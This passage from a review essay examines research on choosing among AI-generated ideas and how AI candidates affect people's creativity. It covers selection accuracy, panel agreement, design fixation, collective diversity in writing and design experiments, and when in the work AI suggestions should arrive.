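The AI ideas may have lost more partly because they had been selected for looking good on paper. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that Claude's ideas came from extensive sampling, whereas each expert contributed one. If whoever chooses from a large pool likes ambitious plans, the chosen ideas will tend to be overambitious, and independent reviewers who share that preference will not correct for it. The experts' ideas had not been selected this way, so their appeal on paper was less inflated.

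Chance in the assignment also exaggerated the difference. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier study. The experts' ideas that they carried out had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all the experts' ideas. Regression to the mean alone would therefore make the AI ideas' scores fall more. Si and colleagues report that the AI ideas lost 1.8 points more in effectiveness than the experts' ideas, but the gap would be about 1.0 point if measured from the averages for all the ideas. The correction is much smaller for excitement, so chance can explain only part of the result.

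What a company should do about this depends on the explanation. A better model might solve the problem if Claude's ideas were simply worse than they seemed. But if choosing from a large pool favours ideas that only look good, the problem will remain with any generator, including people. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to collect a large pool of human ideas, choose the best-looking ones in the same way, and carry those out as well.

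### Choosing before anyone has tried the idea

The execution study also gives a direct estimate of how well experts can pick the best ideas from proposals. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the experts' ideas. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting afterwards (a correlation of −0.32), although with only 24 projects that could be chance.

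For the two groups combined, the correlation for overall scores is about 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.33, so a correlation of 0.3 is still possible. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher than the estimate, because the final scores depend on a few reviewers and on how one researcher carried out the work, and such noise weakens any correlation. Still, the specialists had time to study each proposal, and there is no sign in the data that they could predict the outcome.

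If judgement on paper is this weak, trying out a few candidates can work better than reading many. Suppose a curator reads 100 proposals and chooses one with an accuracy of 0.1. By the formula for the gain from choosing, the winner will be about 0.25 standard deviations better than average. If another curator tries out five proposals drawn at random and judges the results with an accuracy of 0.6, the gain will be about 0.7 standard deviations. Five full research projects would take 515 hours, at 103 hours each, but a mock-up of a product or a trial chapter of a book may take only a day.

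The difference between how an idea looks on paper and how it works in practice matters less when the candidate is already the finished work. A person choosing among poems or posters sees what the audience will see, while someone choosing among ideas for products, businesses or research has to imagine the result. This may be one reason human selection helped in the experiments with poems and haiku.

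The execution study covers only research on new ways of prompting language models, and only one model from 2024. Newer models may plan more realistic experiments.

### How panels come to agree

Companies often leave such choices to a panel, which should help if the members' errors cancel out, but De Freitas and colleagues warn that they may not. Panels that work together for a long time develop shared, mostly unspoken criteria for what looks promising. New members pick these up by watching which ideas succeed, so the panel's judgements become more alike without becoming more accurate. Members may also take an idea more seriously if a senior colleague proposed it.

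A company can spread the same habits much further by training an AI system on its panel's past decisions. A new colleague might question the panel's taste, but the system's output looks neutral. De Freitas and colleagues recommend training such systems on sales or other results where they exist. But only ideas that someone carried out have results, so this training can't show which rejected ideas would have succeeded. To address this gap, they suggest having AI make the strongest possible case for each idea before the panel scores it.

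Written reasons from AI can also weaken people's judgement. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistance in a field experiment on screening early-stage innovations. As De Freitas and colleagues describe the latest version of the work, evaluators who saw only an AI recommendation to pass or fail a submission made better decisions than evaluators without AI, but those who also saw written reasons did no better than evaluators without AI. The evaluators who saw reasons followed the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejection, and paid less attention to the submissions themselves. The effect was strongest in borderline cases, where human judgement should be most useful.

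In an earlier version of the study, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) found that AI rationales swayed subjective judgements at every level of expertise, and that screeners rejected more submissions when they had AI help. Fluent writing may therefore do more harm in an argument about an idea than in a description of it. Readers of the product descriptions in Terwiesch and colleagues' test still had to decide whether the product was good, whereas a rationale gives them a decision and the reasons for it.

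### Should evaluators consider feasibility or novelty first?

The order in which people assess criteria can change which ideas they choose. According to De Freitas and colleagues, Grumbach, Lane and von Krogh found in 2026 that evaluators who assessed feasibility first chose ideas that were more innovative on average, but varied less, than those chosen by evaluators who assessed novelty first. Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming In or Panning Out?* describes a related pilot by Grumbach and Lane that compares evaluators who see AI recommendations on both criteria at once with evaluators who see them in stages. Seeing them in stages may reduce mental effort but may also change which solutions evaluators choose.

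The better order depends on how many of the chosen ideas a company can try. Suppose asking about feasibility first yields ideas worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and asking about novelty first yields ideas worth 4.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A company would do better to ask about feasibility first if it can develop only one idea. If it can try ten and keep the best, it would do better to ask about novelty first, because its best idea would be worth about 7.6, compared with 6.5.

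That advantage depends on recognising the best idea after the trials. With an accuracy of 0.6, the company can expect 6.3 if it asks about novelty first and 5.9 if it asks about feasibility first. With an accuracy of 0.3, both orders give about 5.4 or 5.5. Asking about novelty first is therefore worthwhile only if the company will test several ideas and can learn a lot from the tests.

### Who chooses well?

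Expertise sometimes helps. Research ideas that Si picked by hand scored higher than the ones Claude ranked highest, although the evidence was borderline and the scores were for proposals rather than finished work. But expertise can also hold people back. De Freitas and colleagues discuss expert myopia, in which specialists' habits of thought direct their attention to familiar solutions. The research they cite is about coming up with ideas, and they don't test whether specialists also reject other people's unfamiliar ideas.

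Knowing what a client wants may matter as much as knowing the field. De Freitas and colleagues describe a study by Kireyev and colleagues of 153 idea contests with more than 74,000 submissions. The usual method was to sort submissions by their average expert rating and have someone review them from the top. A prediction model that combined the experts' ratings with an LLM's reduced the number of reviews needed to find all of the sponsors' finalists by 28.4 percent. Most of the improvement came from reweighting the human ratings to better match the sponsors' preferences. The experts had noticed things that mattered to the sponsors, but a plain average hid some of them. The sponsors chose finalists before anyone had carried out the ideas, so the study measures how well a method predicts what a client will pick, not whether the ideas later succeed.

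Knowledge of the setting matters even more when people have to act on what they choose. In a 2024 field experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. On average, the advice made no clear difference to business results, but it helped businesses that had been doing well and hurt those that had been doing badly.

Better selection could explain this. Owners who understand their business can ignore advice that doesn't fit and adapt the rest to their circumstances. Other explanations are possible, because the weaker businesses tended to ask for help with harder problems, and their owners may have had less money to act on good advice. The experiment randomly assigned only access to the adviser, so it can't isolate the effect of owners' skill at choosing advice.

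Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee (2024) studied artists on an online platform who had adopted AI image generators. The artists published more, and viewers were more likely to mark their work as a favourite. The content of their work became less novel on average, but their most novel works became more novel. Artists who explored more novel ideas benefited more, so Zhou and Lee emphasise the skills of exploring ideas and filtering the model's output. This is consistent with the case for curating, but the artists chose whether to adopt the tools. The data also exclude discarded images, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from choosing well and how much from asking for something interesting.

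### Is there one right choice?

All of these measures of accuracy assume that candidates have a true quality for people to detect. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, give reasons to doubt this. They had 27 experts score 307 AI-written product ideas, each based on a patent. The experts had at least five years' experience in the relevant field and used the same written scale for six criteria, such as technical validity, innovativeness and users' need for the product.

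Raters often agreed about as much as they would by chance. Hirota and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For ideas about language technology, alpha was 0.06 for specificity, −0.03 for technical validity and −0.23 for need. Agreement on innovativeness was higher, at 0.33 for language technology and 0.46 for materials chemistry. This is a little surprising, since novelty might seem more a matter of taste than technical validity. In their earlier study, Si and colleagues also found only 56.1 percent agreement between reviewers of research ideas, where guessing would give 50 percent.

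Hirota and colleagues report that experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the upper half than about exact scores. Some of this difference comes from using two different measures. The upper-half measure is the number of ideas that two experts both picked, divided by the number that at least one of them picked. Two people who each chose half the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on this measure but 0 on alpha, the measure used for exact scores, so a higher number for the upper half doesn't by itself show more agreement.

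Better evidence suggests that some of the disagreement reflects stable differences in standards. Hirota and colleagues gave a language model examples of earlier scores and had it predict how a particular expert would score new ideas. On technical validity, the model identified 62 percent of the ideas in the expert's top half when it had seen that expert's own scores, and 46 percent when it had seen other experts' scores. On market size, it identified 67 and 49 percent. An expert's own past scores would not have helped if the scores had been pure noise. On innovativeness, other experts' scores worked better (68 percent against 56 percent), which makes sense if experts' standards for innovativeness are more alike.

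The right remedy depends on why the experts disagree. If they are trying to measure the same thing and making random errors, averaging their scores will give a better choice. If one expert cares about cost and another about prestige, the average may reflect a standard that neither holds. A company then has to decide whose standard counts, preferably that of the people who will use or pay for the result. The novices who chose haiku for other novices already shared their readers' standard, without any special knowledge of poetry.

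Even one person's standard can change over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) challenges the common assumption that scientists judge AI ideas by a fixed standard. A curator who works through a large pool over several days may therefore judge the last candidates differently from the first. Reviewing the finalists together, in a new order, would at least hold them all to the same standard.

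## Does seeing AI candidates narrow what people think of?

A curator who finds none of the AI's candidates good enough has to ask for more or think of something else, and having read the candidates may make it harder to think of something else. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that wants greener transport for a city. One member suggests electric buses, and the team spends an hour on other electric vehicles until an intern who arrived late asks about bicycles. The team was fixated on the electric motor, a feature of its first idea that it kept without ever deciding it was essential.

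### How an example gets in the way

David Jansson and Steven Smith tested fixation in four experiments, published in 1991, by giving designers a problem and showing some of them an example solution. As Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues recount, both groups produced about the same number of designs, but the designers who had seen the example produced designs more like it. In a later experiment, designers who had seen the example also produced less varied and less original designs. Designers in such studies sometimes copy features of the example that don't suit the task.

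One explanation comes from how memory works. Designers look for ideas partly by recalling similar objects, and whatever they have just seen comes to mind first. Each time they recall it, it becomes easier to recall again and blocks the alternatives. Similarly, people who get a few words from a list as a reminder usually recall fewer of the other words than people who get no reminder. On this account, the designer still knows about bicycles but keeps thinking of buses, and the intern had an advantage because nobody had mentioned buses to them.

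Designers can also reject alternatives knowingly, because they are committed to a direction or because their company prefers to stay with what it does well. These choices have little to do with memory, and better examples probably wouldn't change them.

The memory account doesn't predict whether a large pool of AI candidates will narrow what a curator thinks of. A hundred varied candidates could each block an alternative from coming to mind, or each remind the curator of something new. Candidates that all resemble one another are more likely to act like a single example repeated many times.

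### Copying from an example with an image generator to hand

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch as many ideas as they could in 20 minutes for a chatbot's avatar. The chatbot was meant to be kind, loving, caring and intelligent. Everyone saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty worked without any tool, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney V4, an image generator that was current at the time of the experiment in May 2023.

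Two raters who did not know the experiment's purpose counted how many of the robot's features appeared in each sketch. Raters also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types. A sketch's originality was the share of other participants who drew nothing of the same type. The table gives the averages implied by the published statistical models.

| Measure | No tool | Google Images | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
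| Features copied, out of 14 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Sketches per person | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Types of sketch per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Originality (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

People with Midjourney copied about 1.5 more features than people without a tool, and the researchers put the probability that Midjourney increased copying at almost 100 percent. They were less certain about its other effects, with a probability of 76 percent that it reduced the number of sketches, 86 percent that it reduced their variety, and 97 percent that it reduced their originality. The drop in originality was tiny. A typical sketch by someone with Midjourney was of a type that about 10 of the 59 other participants also drew, compared with about 8 for someone without a tool.

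Looking at pictures also used up drawing time. Once the researchers adjusted for this, Midjourney no longer had a clear effect on the number of sketches. A curator at work may have more than 20 minutes, so the drop in sketches might disappear.

Image search increased copying by almost the same amount as Midjourney, and it probably reduced the number and variety of sketches more. The experiment is good evidence that looking at pictures can strengthen fixation, but it doesn't show that AI pictures are worse than others.

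### People prompted for what they had already seen

The participants' prompts help explain why they stayed close to the example even when using Midjourney. They wrote 117 prompts, averaging 3.5 words. Of these, 52 contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring", 67 mentioned a robot or chatbot, and two thirds did at least one of the two. One participant began with "kind loving caring robot", and another said they took the descriptions in the brief and made sure to meet them. Some said they copied words from the brief because they felt stuck.

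Of the 468 images Midjourney then returned, 206 (44 percent) showed humanoid robots much like the example. When the images a participant had just seen shared many features with the example, the participant's next sketch tended to as well (a correlation of 0.56). The correlation doesn't establish that the images caused the copying, because someone already set on drawing robots would also ask Midjourney for them. But some participants admitted to copying. One said, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit".

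Participants who avoided copying the example robot sometimes fixated on Midjourney's images instead. One typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled Midjourney's images. The researchers call this fixation displacement. Their copying score doesn't capture it because a woman's face shares few features with the robot, so the experiment may understate how much people copied overall.

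Another participant did better by changing direction repeatedly, starting with "dragon", moving on to intelligence and an Einstein-like robot, then dropping that too and ending with an abstract design unlike the example. Midjourney could evidently produce varied designs when asked, but a fixated person has trouble thinking of what to ask for.

### Galleries that people did not have to ask for

A curator who browses a ready-made pool doesn't need to write a prompt. *From Metrics to Meaning*, by Walton, Evans and colleagues, reports a large field study of people browsing AI designs in the Genetic Car Designer, a game-like tool the team put online in 2022. Users tried to build a simple two-dimensional car that would travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. Meanwhile, an evolutionary algorithm, an older kind of AI, tested designs of its own and combined and mutated the better ones in each generation.

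Users could edit cars themselves and open four galleries of the cars tested so far. For three of the galleries, an algorithm called MAP-Elites grouped the cars by a feature, such as average wheel size, and showed the best car in each group. The best car with tiny wheels might still be a bad car, so these galleries could include poor designs. The fourth gallery showed a random selection.

In half of the 808 sessions the researchers recorded, the user only watched. In the other sessions, users improved on the best starting car by an average of 373 percent when they opened at least one gallery, compared with 197 percent when they opened none. This looks like evidence against fixation, since people who saw many AI designs ended up with better cars.

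It is weak evidence, however, because users chose whether to open the galleries. Those who did stayed for about 23 minutes on average, compared with about 9 for those who didn't. Keener users may have opened more galleries and also worked harder, and longer sessions gave the algorithm more time to improve the cars by itself. In a laboratory study of 12 engineering students, the researchers fixed the number of generations, and students who used the galleries more did not end up with better cars. Neither study measured how varied or original people's own designs were, so a user who copied a gallery car and adjusted its wheels could score very well while completely fixated on that design.

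The study offers slight evidence that poor examples can be useful. One student, whose first idea of how a car should look had performed badly, deliberately picked weak designs from the galleries to explore new ideas. In an earlier version of the work, *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?*, Walton, Evans and colleagues (2024) found no convincing evidence that the algorithm's galleries helped the design process more than random ones. A curator who sees only the highest-rated candidates may therefore miss useful examples, although a car's score makes it unusually easy to tell which designs are weak.

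### Exploring ideas before making pictures

Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, built a tool called HAICo to keep people from settling on the first finished image they see. A user types in a task and gets a grid of short idea cards, each with a small picture. The tool prompts the model to draw on distant subjects such as mythology, historical events and internet memes. For a poster about spending less time on phones, one card suggested the "interrupting cow" from the joke. The user can edit the cards, ask for more or write new ones before making a full image.

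The tool has a separate mode for refinement. When the user asks for a change, drop-down menus offer several interpretations of the request, so that the tool doesn't automatically use the first one. The user can return to the grid at any point.

Twenty-four people, mostly from computer science, made one set of posters with HAICo and another with ChatGPT. Both tools used GPT-5 and the same image models. Raters gave the HAICo posters an average novelty score of 3.22 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.41 for ChatGPT. The test result implies that no participant made less novel posters with HAICo. With HAICo, each person's posters also differed more from one another (0.48 against 0.36 on a measure of distance between images), and people explored 2.9 distinct ideas, compared with 2.0 with ChatGPT.

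The posters were no more useful, meaning no more likely to change people's behaviour. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, found the same pattern when 36 people designed social media advertisements with and without generative AI. The client's staff and 155 volunteers judged the AI-supported advertisements more creative and unconventional, but no more useful. In some comments, the client's staff praised the colours but complained that the designs were too busy. So when a tool widens the search for ideas, someone still has to judge which unusual ones serve the purpose.

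HAICo differs from ChatGPT in so many ways that we can't tell from the experiment which feature helped. In a separate test, the instruction to draw on distant subjects produced more diverse ideas than simply asking GPT-5 to be creative and diverse, so some of the novelty probably came from the model. Four of the five raters had also taken part in the experiment. They didn't know which tool had produced each poster, but they might have recognised the kind of idea HAICo produces. The results show less narrowing with HAICo than with ChatGPT, but nobody made posters without AI, so we can't tell whether HAICo still narrowed people's ideas.

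At least some of the cards prompted people to come up with their own ideas. One participant saw a card about a Japanese forest-bathing path and thought of a poster showing the view from a tunnel in Yosemite. Others felt they were only choosing among the tool's ideas.

### What decides whether examples narrow or widen?

The avatar and poster experiments suggest that the variety of AI candidates matters a lot. Midjourney mostly showed more robots to people who had already seen one, while HAICo showed people ideas from subjects they hadn't considered. Under the memory account, images similar to the first example would keep reminding people of it, while a distant idea would let them search their memory from a new starting point.

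Writing prompts matters too, because people who are already fixated on an idea can prompt for more images of it. The similar results for Google Images support this, since people also had to choose their own search words. But seeing any polished picture might have the same effect. Researchers could test this by having one person prompt a generator and showing a second person the same images without any prompting. If the second person copied just as much, the images themselves would be the cause.

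How polished an example is may also affect how much people fixate on it. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which rough, partial or abstract examples led to less fixation, and they suggest asking generators for less polished images. A vague sketch leaves the viewer more to work out. HAICo's cards are closer to these rough examples than Midjourney's finished pictures are, but no experiment here changed only the level of detail.

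The easiest precaution for a curator is probably to write down a few directions before looking at any AI candidates, and then to ask for candidates in each direction.

### Better stories that are more alike

Fixation limits one person's ideas. A separate problem arises when many people get ideas from the same model, because they may all find the same new idea. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, measured both the novelty of each person's ideas and their similarity to other people's in one experiment.

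In one experiment, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote without AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Then 600 other people each rated six stories without knowing that AI was involved. They rated novelty by how original and rare a story seemed, and usefulness by whether it suited its audience and could become a book.

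| Compared with writing without AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (points out of 100) | +0.9 | +0.7 |

The writers who could request up to five ideas took an average of 2.6. Their stories were about 5 percent more useful than those of writers who could request only one, which fits the case for choosing from several candidates. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of choosing, since the extra ideas may also have given writers more material to combine.

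Less creative writers gained the most. The researchers had measured creativity beforehand with a ten-word test like the one Hosanagar and Ahn gave ChatGPT. For low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7 percent and usefulness by 11.5 percent, which brought them level with high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

GPT-4's suggestions raised the stories' ratings and also made the stories more alike. The increase in similarity was small in points but larger relative to the scores of stories written without AI, which spanned only 8.1 points. One AI idea raised similarity by about 11 percent of that range, and five ideas raised it by 9 percent. The writers partly anchored on the suggestions, as their stories were about 5 percent closer to GPT-4's ideas than stories written without AI were.

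### When AI ideas make a group more diverse

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect on diversity. They asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas by creativity. Some people saw only examples from earlier participants, while others saw a mix that included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT-3.5. The newest human ideas then became examples for the next person, in chains of 20.

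People who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse set of ideas than people who saw only human ones. The effect was modest. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation between the groups, it was 0.26 when the AI ideas were unlabelled and 0.31 when they were labelled. Seeing AI ideas made no difference to originality, which was scored by a language model whose scores correlate at 0.81 with people's judgements.

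These results conflict with the story experiment largely because the comparison groups differed. Doshi and Hauser compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw no ideas. In the chains, people without AI ideas still saw one another's ideas, and their answers became more alike as each chain went on. This convergence stopped where people saw many AI ideas. AI ideas may therefore widen the range of ideas in a group whose members already copy one another, but narrow it when people would otherwise work separately.

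The two experiments also used AI differently. Volunteers in the chains only ranked the AI ideas and then had to write their own, while the story writers could ask for an idea and build on it. A company might conclude that AI ideas fit better in a shared brainstorm than in a private chat for each employee, though nobody has compared the two directly.

### Does rewarding originality help?

The participants in most of these experiments had no particular reason to stand out. In a real competition, a writer who submits the same story as everyone else will probably lose. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether having a reason to stand out changes how people use AI. In one trial, 200 people wrote a story of 250 to 350 words. In another, 400 people wrote a short sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had an AI assistant and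 had to use it at least once. The assistant in the story trial was GPT-5 mini.

The researchers told some participants that their bonus depended on being more original than the others, and paid it only for the most original entries. They told the rest that their bonus depended on technical quality, with no limit on how many could earn it. Among people using AI, those offered the originality bonus produced more diverse writing, though the difference was statistically significant only for the pitches, not the stories. Writing produced with AI was still less diverse than writing by people working alone.

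Most of the recovered diversity seems to have come from people's own editing. In the story trial, 91 percent of participants with AI asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were strikingly similar, and many began with "I woke up", but people rarely submitted them unchanged. People rewarded for originality kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. In the story trial, they also spent up to 50 percent more time on prompts, without a matching gain in diversity.

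The reward modestly reduced technical quality. The originality bonus was also competitive while the quality bonus was not, so some of the effect may come from competition itself. A third result is relevant to what will happen as people get used to these tools. Participants with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts. However, they had chosen how much to use AI in the past, so experience may not be the cause.

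### Who writes the final version?

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing writing between people and Qwen3-235B, an open-weight AI model from 2025. The tasks were to propose a creative scientific hypothesis and to write a story of three to five sentences from three given words. For each task, the researchers collected 50 answers by people alone, 50 by the model alone, 50 that the model drafted and people finished, and 50 that people drafted and the model finished.

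One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested that the world is an illusion whose creator is erasing the stars, that a huge cloud is drifting past, or that aliens are draining the stars' energy. Qwen's answers included an invisible sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter. Raters scored the model's answers higher on average than people's, but a curator who saw only one of them could not know that other users had received nearly the same one.

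Both ways of sharing the work produced more diverse results than copying the model's answer, but less diverse ones than people working alone. People saved time when they finished the model's draft. When they wrote the draft and the model finished it, the quality was higher, but they saved almost no time. A person who wants to save effort may therefore prefer a different arrangement from an organisation that wants better work.

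Nguyen and colleagues also report that ideas stayed more diverse when people could discuss them back and forth with the model and when the system used a mixture of models and personas. This agrees with the earlier evidence that mixed models and random personas make an AI pool more varied. Part of the remedy therefore depends on tool designers, since individual users can't see how similar their results are to one another's.

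### How everyone can gain while the whole narrows

Collective diversity is the average difference between two works picked at random. Suppose a share x of people use AI. The two works may both come from people without AI, both come from people with it, or come from one of each. Nguyen and colleagues therefore write collective diversity as:

D(x) = (1 − x)² × D₀ + x² × D₁ + 2x(1 − x) × D₀₁

D₀ is the average difference between two works made without AI, D₁ is the average difference between two made with AI, and D₀₁ is the average difference between a work made without AI and one made with it. Suppose D₀ is 1, D₁ is 0.5, and D₀₁ is 1.1 because AI suggests things that people rarely think of.

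| Share of people using AI | Collective diversity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 14% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

The first users make the whole set of works slightly more diverse, because their works differ from everyone else's. Later users mostly add works that resemble earlier users' works. The same model can therefore appear to add variety in a small trial but reduce it once everyone has access. In the data from Nguyen and colleagues, diversity generally declined as use rose. The formula also assumes that people work separately, so it leaves out the copying between people that Ashkinaze and colleagues observed.

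Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. In the example above, if half of 1,000 writers already use AI, one more user lowers collective diversity by only about 0.0005. That writer gets the whole benefit of a better story, while the loss is spread across all readers. So each writer can reasonably use AI even if all of them would prefer the more varied stories they would get if nobody did.

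How much the loss matters depends on who will choose among the works. Suppose a publisher picks one of 100 stories, and AI raises their average quality by 0.3 standard deviations but makes half of the variation in quality common to all of them. By the formula for choosing among similar candidates, a publisher with a selection accuracy of 0.3 gets a slightly better story than before (0.83 standard deviations above the old average instead of 0.75), while one with an accuracy of 0.6 gets a worse story (1.36 instead of 1.51). The two effects cancel out at an accuracy of about 0.41. Good judges lose most when candidates become alike, because they are best at using the differences. A publisher who wants a varied list of ten stories has more to lose than this calculation shows.

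### Do the effects last after people stop using AI?

If AI narrows people's ideas only while they are using it, a company can restore variety by having some of the work done without it, but a lasting effect would be harder to undo. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports randomised experiments in which people practised with an LLM and later worked unaided. The LLM improved their performance while they had it but may have hindered their independent work afterwards. Ideas also remained more alike after people had seen LLM-generated strategies, possibly because people remember a strategy and reuse it, which would be a slower form of fixation.

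Fu and colleagues found no such lasting harm. After each session of designing advertisements, their 36 participants listed unusual uses for an object, a test of divergent thinking, and solved anagrams, a test of convergent thinking. A single 25-minute session with generative AI had no significant effect on either. Divergent thinking increased among people new to these tools relative to those who had used them before, but with so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance.

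Their design would also have hidden an effect that lasted more than a few minutes. Everyone worked both with and without AI, and half used AI first. If AI had changed how those people thought, the change would have carried over into their session without it and reduced the difference between the two conditions. A study of 36 people in one short session also can't rule out a slow change over months of daily use.

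The lasting effect could also be a useful habit. In the poster experiment by Wen and colleagues, a few participants who had used HAICo first later asked ChatGPT for ideas before asking it for an image. Eight of the 24 said they planned to work that way in future.

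## When in the work should AI candidates arrive?

People who write down their own ideas before reading AI candidates may be less prone to fixation, but they have less time to compare and develop the candidates if these arrive late. Experiments on timing seem to give conflicting results about which matters more.

### Thinking first

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments to support a health claim, such as the claim that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. Those who started with their own ideas produced more ideas overall, and their ideas overlapped less with GPT-4's. They also felt more confident in their creative ability and gave themselves more credit for the result.

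Some of this follows from the design, because an idea written before GPT-4 appears can't copy GPT-4's wording, and the overlap score counted shared words. People who thought first also spent about 12 minutes on the task, versus just under 10 for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. The main outcomes were the number, overlap and variety of ideas, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking first led to better ideas.

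When people think first, the AI's help is delayed and they work during the delay. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They had 398 people write a short essay for or against a four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, and another had a chatbot based on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. For a third group, the chatbot offered coaching from the start but wrote text only after an LLM had checked that the person's draft stated a position and gave at least one argument for it. For each person in a fourth group, the chatbot unlocked after the same number of minutes as it had for someone in the third group, whatever the person had written by then.

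Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. People who had earned access spent longer writing than those with an open chatbot but checked the passages faster, and the two groups' total times did not differ significantly. Those who had earned access also sent the chatbot more prompts, so the barrier did not discourage them from using it. Compared with people who had only waited, they also sent more prompts and checked faster. They spotted errors about as accurately and were better at identifying the type of error.

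This suggests that the early work matters more than the delay. However, Su and colleagues recruited the wait-only group after the others, so it may have differed from them in other ways. Participants were also looking for errors in an argument, which isn't the same as recognising a good idea. A curator who has already taken a position may be quicker to see a flaw in a candidate, but could also be quicker to reject one that conflicts with that position.

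### When early suggestions did better

In *Creative Momentum Transfer*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found evidence in favour of introducing AI suggestions early. They asked 247 people for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities, in two rounds of five to seven minutes. Some people saw two or three suggestions from GPT-4 in the first round, some saw the same suggestions in the second, and some saw none. Three experts rated the final answers on seven-point scales.

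Both groups that saw AI suggestions early scored higher on creativity than both groups that saw them late, and all four scored higher than people without AI. The highest-scoring group, which saw early suggestions labelled as AI-generated, averaged 6.01, compared with 4.94 without AI. Its answers were also the closest to GPT-4's suggestions, so early suggestions increased anchoring as well as creativity.

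Late suggestions changed people's answers more abruptly. Scores in the late groups rose by up to 0.88 points between rounds, while people without AI improved by 0.14. Fan and colleagues describe this as a pivot that encourages divergent thinking. But the late groups' answers also moved closer to GPT-4's suggestions as they improved, so the pivot was probably largely towards the AI's ideas.

The early groups may have done better because they had two rounds to work with GPT-4's ideas, while the late groups had one. The suggestions were also good, with an average creativity rating of 5.3 before the experiment, so even a person who mostly adopted one could do better than the average person without AI. People who had listed more uses for a brick in an earlier test gained more from AI, the reverse of what Doshi and Hauser found with stories.

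In another experiment, neither order helped. *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students* reports a trial in which 112 students wrote a story in two stages. AI came first for one group, came second for another, and worked in parallel with a third, while a fourth group wrote alone. Compared with the stories of students writing alone, stories were significantly less creative whether AI came first or second, and working in parallel brought no improvement. With about 28 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, so working in parallel could still have a modest benefit. The losses in both orders suggest that some ways of using AI don't help creativity even when the timing is good.

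### Designers with AI at two stages

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared using AI to generate ideas with using it to carry them out. In the first experiment, 192 students, 84 of them studying design, made a poster to promote a rural county in China. They sketched ideas in the first stage and turned their preferred one into a finished poster in the second. The researchers randomly assigned them to have an image generator (an early version of Stable Diffusion) in the first stage, the second, both or neither. Three design professionals rated the work after each stage.

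When students had the image generator only in the first stage, their ideas from that stage were 1.3 points out of 7 more novel than without it, and they took 7.6 minutes longer. When they had it in both stages, the increases were 0.8 points and 4.4 minutes. Novelty rose about equally for design students and others.

In the second stage, the benefit seemed to depend on expertise. Non-design students who first got the generator at this point improved the novelty of their work by 0.6 points more than those who never had it. Design students gained a statistically insignificant 0.2 points and took 57 percent longer. Hou and colleagues attribute this to expertise fixation, in which people stick to methods that have worked before. A designer who already has a way of building a poster has to reconcile it with a finished image the AI built differently.

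The evidence that the two kinds of student differed in creativity is weak. The 0.4-point gap in novelty could easily be due to chance, and only the gap in visual complexity was statistically significant. The evidence that design students slowed down is stronger, and a second experiment found the same effect with 120 professional designers and Midjourney V6.1, a much newer generator. Professionals who had the generator only in the second stage took almost 15 minutes longer and made more revisions. Their 0.6-point gain in novelty was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of 1.3 points.

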